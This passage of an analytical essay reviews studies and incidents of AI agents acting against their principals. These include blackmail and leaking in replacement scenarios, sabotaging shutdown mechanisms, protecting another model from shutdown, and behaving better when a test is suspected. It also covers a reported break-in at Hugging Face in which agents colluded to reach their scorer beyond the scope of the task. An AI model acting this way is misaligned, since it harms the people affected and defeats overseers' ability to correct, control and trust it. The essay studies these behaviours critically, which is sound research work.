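GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly as an agent would if it cared about its assigned goal and not about its own survival. In the threat-only condition, it had no special goal to protect, and its replacement would have had the same priorities. Blackmail would have served only its own survival, and GPT-4.1 never used it. When leaking would serve its goal, it leaked 99% of the time, even though the prompt guaranteed that it would stay in its job.

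Claude Opus 4 acted harmfully in 86% of runs in the threat-only condition, though it had no clear gain from doing so unless it valued its own continuation. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the replacement would share the company's priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that the incentives created by the threat of replacement best explain the results. This fits the difference between the test and control conditions. But the model may instead be continuing a story in the way the plot suggests, since the test has a machine learn a secret just before its own destruction. The control condition removes the threat and so changes the plot as well as the incentives. Anthropic acknowledged this as a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall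 should eventually go off.

Anthropic also revised the scenarios repeatedly to bring out harmful behaviour and closed off the honest alternatives, which made N very low. The rates therefore don't measure how often these models would choose blackmail if they had a reasonable alternative, or how much a greater risk of failure would deter them.

Unclear instructions explain only part of the behaviour. When Anthropic explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%. Leaking also varied with the assigned goal, from 84% for a goal about individual autonomy to 2% for one that put ethical principles first, in a test of eight goals.

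### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a simulation that looks more like the animal contests. Agents move around a grid, lose energy with each step and die when they run out. They can collect food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

In the harshest trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and both Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. When food was plentiful, agents shared and reproduced without anyone telling them to.

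This resembles payoff-dependent aggression, but the comparison is weak. The two-agent trials had no version with plentiful food, so we don't know how often the same pair would have fought when killing brought less benefit. The larger simulations differed in the number of agents and the available actions as well as in the food supply. All the rates in the two-agent trials are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials.

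GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials in six (83%) to one in six (17%) when the prompt added "You are a player in a simulation game", a sentence that changed none of the payoffs. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Because the agent's energy and options were the same in both versions, the fall fits imitation at least as well as it fits genuine survival instincts, which is how Masumori and Ikegami read it. The prompts also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages it to write like a frightened person. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival reasoning in human writing.

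In another test, researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe and in a third of trials when the path crossed a deadly poison zone. GPT-4.1 complied every time in both versions. But the agents that entered the poison travelled about half as far as those on the safe path, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that refused might have been protecting itself, or might have seen that the task was impossible.

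### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tested whether agents would let people switch them off halfway through a task. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an agent learned that asking for its next question would trigger a shutdown, and Palisade counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

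This resembles Russell's robot, which disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The team concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model treated finishing the questions as its main job. Once the team stated clearly in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting shutdown.

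The prompts in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's first account, range from a polite request to allow shutdown to a demand that this take priority over every other instruction. Models generally resisted less as the wording grew stricter, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

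A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is instrumentally convergent, whatever caused the confusion. This is true of agents that cared only about finishing the task. However, changing the wording shows which instruction an agent puts first but doesn't measure how much it would risk to keep running. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are evidence that it would resist shutdown to finish a task, but not that it wanted to survive for any other reason.

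In a 2026 study, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found models protecting other models. According to Fortune (2026), Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a good history with, although the prompts did not stress completing any goal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found that models almost never sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed their goals.

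Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing obvious by saving the other AI, so this is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent acting harmfully without gaining from it. The researchers suggested in another Fortune (2026) article that the models may have learned from human writing to protect loved ones and even strangers. They also said the models might be generally averse to harming other agents, in which case the rescue would have served something the model valued.

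### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test in which they had to exploit a specified flaw in a program. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

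METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were looking for information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. Many also had other motives, including finding solutions or records of earlier attempts (89 agents), getting shared infrastructure or credentials (66), and helping other agents (21). An AI model sorted these motives, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully.

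Some agents weighed their chances explicitly. One considered an experiment that would give the others information about the scoring. It was already more than 90% confident in its answer. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own attempt, so it cancelled the experiment. Agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway were more willing to take such risks. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

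That is the reasoning of Grafen's desperado, except that other agents benefited, so the volunteers were more like the ant queens that give way to their sisters. Training may have encouraged this behaviour, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

The attack was also based on a mistake. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had found a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that the test's published code does include such a check, so the agents' belief was reasonable. They didn't need the break-in to pass, but it made sense given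 the payoffs they expected.

Misread instructions are a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and METR found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it." This evidence counts against LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked. The agents may, however, have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

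Imitation may explain some of the language. For example, when one agent pressed another to keep a promise to risk its own attempt, the second reasoned that its gut feeling was against doing so but that fairness favoured it. Imitation seems less able to explain several days of technical work towards a definite aim. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

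The incident is strong evidence that agents will do serious harm for an instrumental gain. It is weaker evidence that they would act differently if the payoffs changed, because nobody ran the same agents with a higher risk of failure or a more acceptable way to report an impossible task. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined, though many of those may never have found the messages.

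METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stood by its conclusions.

### When a system suspects a test

An agent may behave better when it recognises a test. To check for this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting. In 500 runs, the model called the scenario real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scenario real and 6.5% of those where it called it a test.

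This looks like sensitivity to payoffs, since an agent under observation can expect people to catch it. But the model might have treated the test as a question whose right answer was restraint, or stopped playing a character once it noticed that the story was fictional. Anthropic did not choose which runs the model would consider real, so whatever led the model to call a scenario real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. The model's written reasoning may not show what determined its behaviour.

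Okamoto and colleagues placed their purchasing assistant in an ordinary workplace chat to make the test harder to recognise. Ozer and Nti dropped a condition in which chatbots could remember earlier conversations after one chatbot asked whether the questions were for their paper on cheating by AI. But a note about an auditor might itself make a task look more like a test, so part of Kimi K3's improvement could come from recognising the experiment.

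The agents at Hugging Face attacked because they knew they were taking a test. They often discussed how to fool the automatic scorer and very rarely how to hide from people. Knowing they would be evaluated did not make them behave well, because they expected the scorer to reward a convincing result and gave little thought to the people who would later read the records.
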